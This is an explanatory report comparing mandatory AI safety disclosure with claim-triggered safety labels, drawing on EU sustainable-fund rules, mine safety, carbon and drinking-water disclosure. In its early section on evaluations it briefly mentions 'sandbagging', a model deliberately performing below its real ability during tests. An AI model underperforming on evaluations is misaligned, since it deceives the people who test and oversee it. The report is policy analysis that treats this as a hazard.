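# Mandatory AI Safety Metrics and Safety Labels Compared

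## What safety disclosure and safety labels are

In AI safety disclosure, companies that build artificial intelligence publish information about the harm their products could do and the steps they take to prevent it. Much of this disclosure is still voluntary, and companies choose what to include. Governments that want firmer rules have two main options. A *disclosure duty* legally requires every covered developer to publish or file specified information, regardless of what the developer claims about its products. A *claim-triggered label* is a mark that a product must qualify for and carry only if its seller claims the product is safe.

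Food packaging has examples of both mandatory disclosure and claim-triggered labels, though people call both "labels". The maker of a packet of biscuits must print a nutrition panel whether or not the packet makes health claims. A grower can sell carrots without a certificate and needs one only to call them organic. Legislatures decide which companies a disclosure duty covers, and several AI laws do so based on the computing power used in training. The rules for a claim-triggered label apply only to sellers who choose to make the claim.

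Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied disclosure duties in many fields. They noted that journalists, consumer groups and rivals all look for information about risky products, but private parties cannot compel anyone to disclose it, and only government can require everyone to use the same measures, format and timing. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, proposed standardized, mandatory disclosure for AI, modeled on company accounts. A standards body would define the metrics, a regulator would require them and auditors would check them, starting from the measures that developers already use to run their own systems. A *safety metric* is a figure with a fixed definition that bears on how likely or how severe the harm from an AI system is. The auditors would provide *assurance*, an independent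 check that a report or label is accurate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also pairs requirements to publish with independent verification of safety claims.

O'Reilly also mentions an older alternative, the optional Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical goods, which manufacturers adopt because buyers trust it. A claim-triggered label is stricter because sellers need the mark to call a product safe, though they don't need it if they make no safety claim.

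No published study seems to compare the two instruments directly for AI, so any conclusion has to rely on evidence from other fields and early experience with AI laws.

### Models, developers and ESG reporting

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI *model* as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A *system* combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter. The *developer* creates the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the *deployer* as whoever uses AI inside an organisation or in products for customers. One company can be both; for example, OpenAI builds the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can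 be made to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. It also lists the hazard of "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test.

In ESG (environmental, social and governance) reporting, companies publish figures and statements on matters such as emissions, workplace injuries and board composition. Investors use these reports to choose what to hold, and the EU's rules for investment funds built on them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount the history of climate reporting in *Unmitigated?*. Companies at first reported in whatever format and language they liked. In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures issued common recommendations, researchers used the reports that followed to track what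 companies were doing, and mandatory international standards later absorbed the framework. Saeri and colleagues place AI risk reporting at the start of the same process. ESG reporting is probably the closest precedent for AI safety metrics, though an imperfect one, since emissions are measured in tonnes and AI harm has no agreed unit.

### From information to changed conduct

Safety disclosure and safety labels both rely on information to influence developers, and neither orders a developer to make anything safer. Someone has to produce the information, and a reader has to receive it, understand it, and act differently because of it. The developer then has to notice and conclude that a safer product is the best response.

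Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this chain the action cycle, and they distinguish policies that change behaviour from policies that achieve their aims. Their example is the nutrition panel, introduced partly to reduce heart disease. If shoppers read it and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the panel has changed their behaviour without reducing their risk of heart disease. Similarly, customers might leave a model with a poor published score for insults and choose one that is more polite but more likely to write malware when asked.

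Information tends to affect people's decisions, on their account, when readers value it, can understand it, and see it when and where they choose. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to post an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Early research credited the grades with shifting revenue from C restaurants to A restaurants, and with cleaner kitchens and fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. State schemes for reporting hospital errors covered a more urgent subject but had largely failed by 2004. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert judgement, the people present often did not know that a mistake had happened, and patients kept asking their doctors and relatives where to go.

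A label leaves the reader less to do, because an assessor works through the test results and the buyer only has to recognise a mark. In return, the buyer accepts someone else's view of how safe is safe enough. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests this may be a fair trade-off. Participants in a simulated market of ten AI systems, some of them bad, did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could delegate each decision to a system of their choice. Those who saw only an accuracy score avoided bad systems much more often, although the score helped less as bad systems came to dominate the market. Another group, given full information about quality, also avoided the bad systems, but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten, and lost around 20% compared with delegating every time. Quality here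 meant accuracy and good data, not safety, so the result applies only loosely to safety labels, but it is some evidence against assuming that more figures lead to better choices.

The two instruments also differ in how developers can respond to a bad result. A developer that has to publish a bad figure can improve the product, put up with the embarrassment or find a way to make the figure look better. A developer can respond more easily to failing to earn a label, by no longer making the claim.

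### Who the readers are and what they can do

Ordinary buyers can respond to safety disclosures by choosing another product, but only if they read them. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users of generative AI for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Fourteen had chosen a tool mainly because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that the tool protected them. Thirteen said they had skimmed the official documents. A few wanted independent evaluations, and one compared the idea to certified organic food. The sample was small and recruited online, so it may not represent the public, and the questions were about security and privacy. Still, nothing in the answers suggests a ready audience for a table of test results. Business buyers are better placed, since they can run their own tests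 and write conditions into a contract.

Investors can sell their shares, vote or question management, but they currently have little information to act on. From the public documents of 200 very large listed companies, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest acknowledge no AI risk. Developers of general-purpose AI in the sample acknowledged discrimination (85%) far more often than misalignment (15%), the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out unlisted companies, including several leading developers. If insurers get numbers they can use to set premiums, they are a more demanding audience than most shoppers because they can charge more or refuse cover.

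Regulators can investigate, fine and write standards. Researchers and journalists can recompute a figure, notice what it leaves out and explain the result in plain words. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, which in the United States they can do under the Lanham Act. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola under that law while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating POM's own health claims. A bare pass mark suits a buyer in a hurry but is of little use to most of these readers. Insurers and researchers, for example, need the figures behind it.

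### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues examined laws that require developers to describe their training data, and found three ways such laws fall short. They wrote about data, but safety metrics and labels could fall short in the same ways.

The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their name and likeness needs some way to query the training data, but the reviewed laws require only general descriptions of it. A safety law would have this gap if it aimed to keep AI from helping with biological weapons but required only a written policy. A safety label would have it if a "safe" rating were based on tests for rude language but parents took it to cover self-harm.

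The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what anyone can make them disclose truthfully. Nutrition labels, the usual model for AI proposals, are a discouraging precedent. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agency later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, it obtained two court injunctions for misleading labels. Enforcement is technically harder for AI because an outsider who can only query a finished model cannot confirm most statements about how its developer trained it.

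The *outcome gap*, which the paper also calls the impact gap, occurs when even accurate, well-chosen information does not change behavior. Readers may not understand the information, or they may have no better option if every capable model has the same fault. Companies may also respond in ways nobody wanted. For example, after US law made sesame a declared allergen, more products listed it, because over-reporting sesame is less risky for a food maker than leaving it off the label.

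Mary Graham gives some reason for patience in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, her 2023 essay on AI transparency. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise company reports, and they left out railroads and banks. Decades of crises and a growing profession of auditors and analysts with a stake in the system improved the reports. There may not be decades to improve AI disclosure in the same way.

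### Harm to the buyer and harm to everyone else

Some harm from an AI product falls on whoever chose it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that uses a chatbot to answer customer questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency therefore has a strong incentive to look for a safer model, and a trustworthy label would help it find one.

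Other harm falls on people who had no say, such as a woman whose face is used in a fake nude image or a hospital that a criminal attacks with code a model wrote. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls these people affected stakeholders, and economists call the harm an externality. A buyer has little reason to weigh it, and the criminal would prefer a model that fails the safety test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that where such harm is large and outsiders can see little, liability rules must give companies a reason to prevent it, because disclosure alone will not.

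Congress could have required a label on leaded petrol and left drivers to choose, as Fung and colleagues note, but it banned the fuel because lead can damage children's brains and legislators would not accept some communities breathing more of it than others. *Full Disclosure* treats global warming as a problem of overusing a shared resource, which better information for buyers does not solve. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, found that environmental disclosure rules often fail to change behaviour, and that rules that work through legal mechanisms do better than those that rely on persuasion or economic pressure.

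Disclosure can still help prevent harm to third parties, but for this it depends less on buyers than on readers who can act on others' behalf, mainly regulators, courts and the researchers who inform them. A disclosure duty can give these readers information, whereas a label aimed at buyers mostly cannot protect third parties unless its criteria cover harm to them and buyers want the label for some other reason.

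### Three invented developers

*Safety-washing* is presenting a product or company as safer than the evidence supports, just as greenwashing exaggerates environmental benefits. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of research on automated detection, cites an Australian regulator's 2022 sweep of 247 businesses, which found that 57% made misleading environmental claims. The word "safe" is at least as vague as "green". It can mean that a product is polite, protects privacy, resists hackers or won't help someone build a bomb, so a company can choose whichever meaning its product already meets. Some companies do this in good faith, because people who work on AI disagree about which dangers matter most.

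A hypothetical example has three developers and one metric, the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that a model answers. A safety label requires a score of 5% or less. Developers A and B both advertise safety, but A's model tests well and B's tests badly. Developer C sells models to businesses and says nothing about safety, and its model tests exactly as badly as B's.

| Developer | Advertises safety | Dangerous requests answered | Under a disclosure duty | Under a claim-triggered label |
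|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2% | Must publish 2% | Earns the mark |
| B | Yes | 30% | Must publish 30%; may go on advertising | Must improve or drop the claim |
| C | No | 30% | Must publish 30% | Out of reach |

The label rule corrects B's advertising but may not change its model. If B deletes the word "safe" from its website, it is in the same position as C and can keep selling a model with the same 30% figure. The disclosure duty lets B keep its advertising but puts a number next to it that A's sales staff, a journalist or a consumer authority can quote. A has costs under both rules, and under the label rule it might decide that the claim is not worth the price of the assessment and drop it too, so buyers would lose a true statement.

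C is the hard case for labels. In theory, customers should infer from C's failure to disclose that its safety is poor, because good sellers reveal their quality, the next best follow so as not to look worse, and eventually only the bad ones disclose nothing. Erlei and colleagues summarise evidence that this process often stalls because sellers publish favourable information and withhold the rest. Pressure from C's customers may not fully make up for this. In Tsoy's economic model, competition pushes firms that build on an AI model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the AI model's provider may spend too little because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. A label could still affect C indirectly, but only if a deployer chose to make a safety claim, such as a bank that wanted to advertise a "safe" assistant built on C's model and needed C's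 test results to qualify. Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors that harm C's customers, and even this customer pressure is missing when the harm falls on other people.

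## How European fund disclosure turned into labelling

Since March 2021, European fund managers have faced choices much like those of the three invented developers. Many investment funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares or bonds, advertise themselves as green. The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) required managers to explain such claims but set no standard for making them. Banks, advisers and savers used the law's categories as grades of greenness anyway, and in November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to replace them with labels that funds must meet set requirements to use. This history is the closest real test of the choice between mandatory metrics and labels, although economists disagree about what the SFDR achieved.

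### What Articles 6, 8 and 9 required

The categories take their names from articles of the regulation. Under Article 6, the manager of any fund had to explain how they weighed sustainability risks (environmental or social events that could hurt returns) or why those risks did not matter. Article 8 covered funds that "promote" environmental or social characteristics, and the manager had to show how the fund met them. Article 9 covered funds with sustainable investment as their objective, and the manager had to show how the fund attained it. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), firms with more than 500 employees also had to publish the main harms linked to their investments, using a set list of indicators, while smaller firms could either do the same or explain why they did not.

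Article 6 was purely a disclosure duty, while Articles 8 and 9 were hybrids of disclosure and labelling. The seller's own claim triggered them, as it would trigger a label, but the seller then only had to document the claim, not meet any standard. Dai, Ormazabal and colleagues explain in *Imposing Sustainability Disclosure on Investors* (2025) that a manager could come under Article 8 by keeping certain industries out of the fund or by treating emissions as one consideration among several. Article 9 was stricter on paper, since every investment had to be sustainable, but managers judged that by their own criteria. The legal definition required an investment to serve an environmental or social objective, do no significant harm to any other such objective and go to well-governed companies. Managers applied this definition in different ways, so their figures for how much of a portfolio was "sustainable"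 differed widely.

The EU also brought in its rules in an awkward order. The detailed disclosure templates applied only from January 2023, so for almost two years managers wrote their disclosures without a common format. They needed many of the figures from the companies in their portfolios, most of which did not yet have to report them. In the Commission's consultation, 176 of 180 financial firms said they had trouble getting good data. In a sample of 12,000 companies and other issuers, none had reported on every mandatory indicator. Large EU companies covered about 30 to 40% of the environmental indicators, and small and medium-sized ones covered almost none. Fund managers filled the gaps with their own estimates or with estimates bought from data vendors, and the EU had no rules on how to make them.

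### How article numbers became grades

The resulting documents were long and technical, and few savers could use them. Sellers and buyers used the article numbers as shorthand instead, calling Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green". *The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the EU's financial supervisors that marketing material had used the two articles as "quality labels" from the outset. Many funds gave their article number on their website and in their prospectus with little or no description.

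The article numbers worked poorly as grades for funds. By June 2024, according to the Commission, 57.6% of EU funds came under Article 8, the "light green" category, and 3.4% under Article 9. The Article 8 funds had very different ambitions. Article 9, the top category, was also unreliable. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scheitza, Busch and Metzler, which found that only 37% of Article 9 funds met the study's impact requirements.

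In late 2022, with tighter disclosure requirements on the way, managers moved funds holding several hundred billion euros from Article 9 down to Article 8. They gave up a claim, as the invented developer B did when it deleted the word "safe" from its website. Allcott and colleagues studied funds that changed category once and found that downgraded funds did not lose money to other funds. Their portfolios also hardly changed. Emissions rose a little after a downgrade, but the overall change was not statistically significant.

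### Whether savers moved their money

Most studies of the SFDR use difference-in-differences. Researchers compare how a group affected by the law and a group unaffected, or less affected, changed over the same period, and attribute the difference between the two changes to the law. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, so the results depend heavily on the choice of comparison group and the length of the period studied before the law.

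Becker, Martin and Walter reported an early, favourable result in *The power of ESG transparency*. They matched each Article 8 or 9 fund with an Article 6 fund of similar age, size, returns and inflows, and followed them until June 2021. In the first four months after the categories became public, the Article 8 and 9 funds took in about 0.5 percentage points more money a month than would be expected from their earlier record and their matches. If that had lasted a year, it would have added about 6% to a fund's assets, enough for a manager to notice. Only the estimate for Article 8 funds was precise enough to distinguish from zero, though the estimate for Article 9 funds was similar in size.

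Allcott and colleagues found no such effect. They followed 13,582 funds on sale in the EU from nine months before the law took effect in March 2021 to nine months after. Article 8 and 9 funds attracted more money than Article 6 funds both before and after, and the gap did not widen. Only the estimate for Article 8 funds that invest in shares came near statistical significance, and it was 0.03 of a standard deviation. Funds did not gain money when they moved up a category or lose it when they moved down.

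The two teams studied different periods and used different controls. The earlier paper's comparison period starts in September 2019, so it includes the market crash of spring 2020, and its "after" period is very short. Allcott and colleagues started in June 2020 and also compared funds within the same investment category month by month, so that a good season for large European companies, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. It is hard to tell which difference matters most. Allcott and colleagues' results changed little when they allowed for swings in demand for ESG funds.

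They also list several other papers that link a greener SFDR category to larger inflows, including ones by Ferriani, by Spaans and co-authors, and by Fabiani and co-authors. Another of these, by Emiris, Harris and Koulischer, studied the period just after the law took effect and found that greener funds took in more money. Allcott and colleagues reproduced that pattern but showed that it predated the law. Their result looks more reliable because it has a longer follow-up and a separate test on funds that changed category at different times.

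### Whether the portfolios got greener

A disclosure law could also influence fund managers directly, even if no savers read the disclosures, if managers would rather make a portfolio more sustainable than publish an embarrassing figure. Becker and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the sustainability ratings that the research firm Morningstar gave to 9,722 EU funds and 15,896 American ones. After the EU adopted the law in November 2019, the average EU rating rose by 0.027 more than the American one on a scale from one to five. That is a tiny change, and the data include only three months from before the adoption, which is little basis for establishing a trend.

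Dai and colleagues had a longer record and found a larger effect. They studied 2,487 actively managed share funds from 2015 to 2022 and calculated the average emissions of the companies in each portfolio, weighted by the size of the holding. They compared Article 8 and 9 funds with funds outside those articles whose managers had signed the UN's voluntary Principles for Responsible Investment. Both groups had therefore professed an interest in sustainability, but only the Article 8 and 9 funds had to document it under the SFDR. Emissions in the two groups moved in parallel until 2019. After that, emissions from the companies' own operations fell by 15.4% more in the Article 8 and 9 portfolios, and total emissions, including those of suppliers and customers, fell by 9.0% more. With five other comparison groups, the estimate for the companies' own operations ranged from 13.4% to 20.4%.

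Two further checks point to disclosure as a cause. The effect was much weaker for funds on sale in France, where investors had been subject to a similar law since 2016, and stronger for funds that started with dirtier portfolios, whose disclosures would have been more embarrassing.

Allcott and colleagues describe the effect on portfolios as minimal, but in their data the emissions of Article 8 portfolios fell by 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. They call this modest because funds differ so much that 8% is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Comparing the fall with the standard deviation makes sense for a regulator who wants to know whether a green fund is greener than its rivals, but someone adding up tonnes of carbon might prefer the percentage.

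Researchers disagree about what caused the fall in emissions. Allcott and colleagues found that the emissions of Article 8 funds seemed to be falling even before the law was announced, and people in the industry told them that the funds were already cutting their emissions. They saw no fall in the emissions of Article 9 funds. Dai and colleagues date the drop to 2020, a year before the duties applied, and interpret it as managers preparing for them. They concede that funds already becoming greener may have chosen the greener categories. To reduce this problem, they instead counted as affected the EU-based funds that had signed the UN principles at the start of the period, which gave a drop of 13.3% rather than 15.4%. The law therefore seems likely to have had some effect on portfolios, though 15% is probably near the upper end.

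| Study | Funds | Compared with | Money flowing in | Portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 9,722 EU funds, to June 2021 | US funds for ratings, Article 6 funds for money | Up 0.5 points a month for four months | Rating up 0.027 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Allcott and colleagues | 13,582 funds on sale in the EU | Article 6 funds | No effect | Emissions down about 8% for Article 8 funds, unchanged for Article 9 |
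| Dai and colleagues | 2,487 active share funds, 2015 to 2022 | Funds outside Articles 8 and 9 whose managers had signed the UN principles | Not studied | Emissions down 9.0% to 15.4% more than in comparison funds |

A portfolio can also become greener without reducing pollution. When a manager sells shares in a steelmaker, another investor buys them, and the steelmaker may pollute as much as before. Dai and colleagues attributed about a third of the fall in companies' direct emissions to companies cutting their own emissions, and most of the rest to managers' trading. When they held each portfolio fixed as it stood in 2019 to exclude trading, the extra fall in direct emissions shrank from 15.4% to 3.2%.

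If the portfolios did change while savers' money did not move, managers were responding to something other than lost customers, perhaps the prospect of a regulator or newspaper comparing a fund's name with its holdings. Dai and colleagues suggest public enforcement as one explanation, and the fall was larger for funds sold only in countries with stronger environmental records. Prosecutions are still rare, but German police raided the fund manager DWS in 2022 over allegations that it had misled investors about green investments.

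### Why the categories told savers so little

Most savers who wanted green funds had already found them. Before the law took effect, 86% of the funds that became Article 9 funds had a sustainability mandate, compared with 0.3% of those that became Article 6 funds. Commercial ratings were also freely available, and the new category often repeated information already in the fund's name.

Most savers also did not understand the SFDR. In July 2024 Allcott and colleagues surveyed 1,465 investors across eleven EU countries, and only 23.5% had heard of it. Of those, 42.3% knew that Article 9 was the greenest category, whereas 67.5% could identify the top score in Morningstar's system of one to five globes.

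The same people then took part in an experiment. Each divided €1,000 among four funds, two from Article 6 and one each from Articles 8 and 9, with no sustainability information. They then did the same with different funds and some sustainability information, which varied at random from person to person. Two participants, drawn by lot, would have one of their choices carried out with real money. Showing the categories in the industry's usual format raised the share going to the Article 9 fund by 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A format that gave a short, plain definition of each category and coloured the funds orange, yellow or green raised the share by 10.1 points. It also outperformed Morningstar's globes on a combined measure of green investment.

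The participants were young, mostly male and well educated, and they were shown the information, whereas real savers have to look for it. Even so, the study was carefully designed and the difference between the two formats was large, which is evidence against the idea that savers are simply indifferent.

Label designers should also worry that a clear label on a weak standard misleads people more effectively than a confusing one. The coloured format worked by making a category easy to read, but the category still had no entry standard. If the EU had adopted the colours in 2021 and changed nothing else, savers would probably have put more money into Article 9 funds, including the large share that fell short of the impact requirements in the 2022 study.

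### The move to labels

The Commission proposed a replacement, known as SFDR 2.0, in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 19 November 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *SFDR 2.0* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Council's press release, describes three categories. *Sustainable* products contribute to sustainability goals, *Transition* products invest in companies or projects on a credible path towards those goals, and *ESG Basics* products take ESG into account without meeting the stricter tests. At least 70% of a product's investments must follow its category's strategy, and it must not invest in certain harmful industries. Only products in a category may make ESG claims in their names and marketing.

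These labels are claim-triggered, and two of them require some figures to be disclosed. According to the Turkish newspaper Milliyet's report on the deal, *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* (2026), Sustainable products must report on greenhouse gases and biodiversity, and Transition products on greenhouse gases and fossil fuel use. This gives analysts at least a few comparable numbers in addition to the simple mark that buyers see.

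According to *SFDR 2.0* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, a Sustainable product automatically meets the 70% test if 20% of its money is in activities aligned with the EU Taxonomy, the official classification of green economic activities. The Commission had proposed 15%. The final text is not yet public, and the rules will apply two years after publication, so savers will not see the new categories before the end of 2028.

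The EU already had some criteria for fund names. Guidelines from its markets supervisor, ESMA, have applied to new funds since November 2024 and to existing ones since May 2025. A fund with an ESG word in its name must devote at least 80% of its investments to the matching characteristics or objectives. The German environmental group Urgewald (2026) pointed out that a fund that advertises ESG criteria but has no such word in its name faces no binding minimum standard on fossil fuels. SFDR 2.0 would close most of that gap by covering marketing material as well as names.

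Britain went directly to labels. Since July 2024 its Financial Conduct Authority has let managers use four voluntary labels, called Sustainability Focus, Sustainability Improvers, Sustainability Impact and Sustainability Mixed Goals. Here too, at least 70% of a fund's assets must follow the sustainability objective. The British rules are softer than the EU's in one respect, because a fund with no label may still use many green terms if it publishes much the same information as a labelled fund and says why it has no label, though it may not call itself "sustainable". Managers can therefore make true but modest claims without a label.

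### The objections to the deal

Most of the public argument has been about oil and gas. The Commission's proposal banned Transition funds from investing in companies that develop new coal, oil or gas projects, according to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0*. In June 2026 the member states dropped that ban, according to ESG Today's *EU Member States Propose Dropping Exclusion of Fossil Fuel Companies*. Under the deal, a fossil fuel company can count towards a Transition fund's 70% if it puts at least 20% of its capital spending into Taxonomy activities, raises that share over time and has a dated plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement.

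Net Zero Investor's *Fossil fuel expansion to be permitted under new SFDR transition fund rules* reports that one campaigner told members of the Parliament they faced a vote for or against "a fossil fuel future". A Council spokesperson replied in the same article that fossil fuel companies can help the transition, for example by developing low-carbon fuels or building charging points for electric cars. According to Legal 500's *SFDR 2.0 Update* (2026), the Parliament had also wanted to require that, over three years, a company spend more on Taxonomy activities than on expanding fossil fuels. Neither law firm's summary of the deal includes that condition.

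The campaigners have the stronger case on one detail, the emissions plan. According to William Fry, the plan has to cover the company's own operations and the energy it buys. Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its products, and the plan can leave these emissions out. A company could therefore meet every condition and still be drilling new wells. A saver who buys a "Transition" fund would probably be surprised to find such a company in it, which is another case of the specification gap.

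ShareAction's *Commission's SFDR review misses the mark*, a statement by a campaign group for responsible investment, criticised the November 2025 proposal on different grounds. Isabella Ritter, the group's EU policy officer, said that the Commission had removed safeguards that help people understand the real-world impact of their investments. The proposal moved towards labels and cut disclosure, so savers and researchers would have less information about a firm as a whole or about funds that make no sustainability claims. Eurosif's *SFDR review* (2026), a press release by a European association for sustainable investment, welcomed disclaimers on uncategorised products but asked for clearer disclosure of holdings that a fund keeps only to spread risk, not to meet its objective.

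Fund managers objected to the limits on what they could say in marketing. The Commission's version would have covered funds sold only to professional investors, and Mondaq's article argued that the limits would make it hard to develop any sustainability features for such a fund. The deal lets these funds opt out. National Law Review's *Council Position on SFDR Reform Agreed* (2026) reports the Council's reasoning that professionals do not need the same standardised information as ordinary savers.

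### How far the comparison with AI goes

Anyone with a list of a fund's holdings can look up each company's emissions, work out the fund's total, and check whether 70% of the money is where the manager says it is. Nobody can yet check the safety of an AI model this way, because there is no full list of its behaviours. Tests sample only some of them, and the results depend on how hard the testers push and which safeguards are switched on. An AI label with a numerical pass mark would face every problem that the SFDR had with definitions, plus a measurement problem that the SFDR mostly did not have.

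The problems with definitions and data are therefore the lesson that transfers most safely to AI. Managers disagreed about how much of a fund was "sustainable" even when they knew its holdings, because the law did not set a method for calculating the share. They also lacked data because the EU regulated funds before it regulated the companies they invest in. If legislators create a label for AI products before they require test results from model developers, deployers will probably fill the gaps with estimates, as fund managers did.

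Legal categories can also turn into marketing. EU legislators did not intend Article 9 of the SFDR as a badge, but it became one because it was the shortest description a salesperson could give. An AI law that sorts developers or models into tiers invites the same use, and a company could present its filing of a safety report as proof that its model is safe. Legislators can prevent this by setting real criteria for the tiers or by banning companies from citing the filing in advertising. This is much easier to do at the start. The EU will have taken more than seven years to get from Article 9 to a category with an entry test.

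The evidence on savers is harder to apply to AI. SFDR categories moved little money partly because savers could already identify green funds by their names and ratings. Interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest that users of AI products know much less about safety. New information might therefore matter more to them, if its format were closer to the coloured one than to the usual one.

The split that Dai and colleagues found between trading and real emission cuts also has a counterpart in AI. A fund manager can improve a published figure in an afternoon by selling some shares. A business that uses AI can similarly switch to a model with better scores, which helps its own customers. The switch makes AI safer for everyone else only if the developer it left responds by improving its model. If the fund data are any guide, such improvements are the smaller part of the effect and take longer to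 appear.

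## Effects of disclosure and labels in other industries

European fund managers made their portfolios somewhat greener even though savers hardly moved their money. Economists have found a similar pattern elsewhere, with companies often behaving better after a disclosure law whether or not many people read what they publish. The best studies of mandatory metrics cover American mines, British carbon emissions and American tap water. The evidence on labels, which comes from restaurant grades, food packaging and app stores, is weaker.

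How far each case applies to AI depends partly on whether anyone could measure the quantity and compare it across companies, how easily a company could fake it, and whether the figure reached someone with the power to act on it.

### Publishing figures that already existed

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires any company that owns an American mine and reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to list its serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in those reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must also file a separate notice within four business days.

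The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, had already been publishing this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the website, and it listed records by mine, so outsiders could not easily tell how a whole company was doing.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to other mines, before and after the law required safety records in financial reports. Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell about 11% and injuries fell 13% at mines with SEC-registered owners. The drop in injuries is more convincing evidence of improved safety, since a mine might reduce citations just by getting better at paperwork. Coal miners at the affected mines also produced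 less per hour, which cost the owners about 0.9% of revenue.

The main challenge to this result is that public anger over the disaster may have frightened SEC-registered companies more than private ones, even without a new law. Christensen and colleagues tested this using a 2006 mine-safety law, which Congress also passed after fatal accidents but which covered every mine. The two groups responded to that law alike, and their safety records moved in parallel from 2000 until 2010. Together, these checks make the evidence strong for a study of a single law.

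Since autumn 2013, listed UK companies have had to state in their annual reports the greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Much of this information was already public, because factories in the EU's carbon market had to report verified emissions to an open register. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) covers 729 of these sites, matched to their ultimate owners, from 2009 to 2018. Emissions fell by about 8% more at sites with British owners than at sites with owners elsewhere in the EU. Emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10% more, so the companies weren't simply producing less. Their profit margins did not measurably change.

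The sample had only 24 British companies, though. The gap opened as soon as the rule applied, held for about two years and then closed. With a shorter pre-law baseline, the estimated effects on emissions and on emissions per unit of output fell to between about 5% and 10%. But Downar and colleagues left out sites that shut down, even temporarily, and counting those would have made the effects larger.

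The largest effect was on tap water. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on the contaminants in their water and any violations of legal limits. The law originally made suppliers with at least 10,000 customers mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could print it in a newspaper or, if they were very small, hand it out on request. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 for *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008). Suppliers that had to mail their reports cut violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Before the law, large suppliers in the state averaged about one violation every two years.

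In a national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) matched similar suppliers on either side of the size thresholds and found that health violations fell by about 33%. The improvement lasted for at least the four years they could observe. They could not confidently detect much additional effect from mailing the report or posting it online, so the requirement to publish at all seems to account for most of the improvement.

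Water suppliers could cheat more easily than mine owners because they sample their own water, while government inspectors write mine citations. Bennear had earlier found suppliers in Massachusetts sampling in ways that avoided detecting violations. Checking for this nationally would have meant collecting paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers, so nobody knows how much of the 33% it explains. Suppliers could also have killed more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which creates by-products that may cause cancer, but Baker and colleagues ruled this out because violations for those by-products did not rise.

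### Whether readers or companies moved first

*Full Disclosure* describes an action cycle in which readers act on disclosed information and the company then responds. Mine safety disclosure comes closest to this. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, more than after citations that appeared only on the inspectors' website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Managers may also have improved safety because they expected these reactions, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the reactions themselves.

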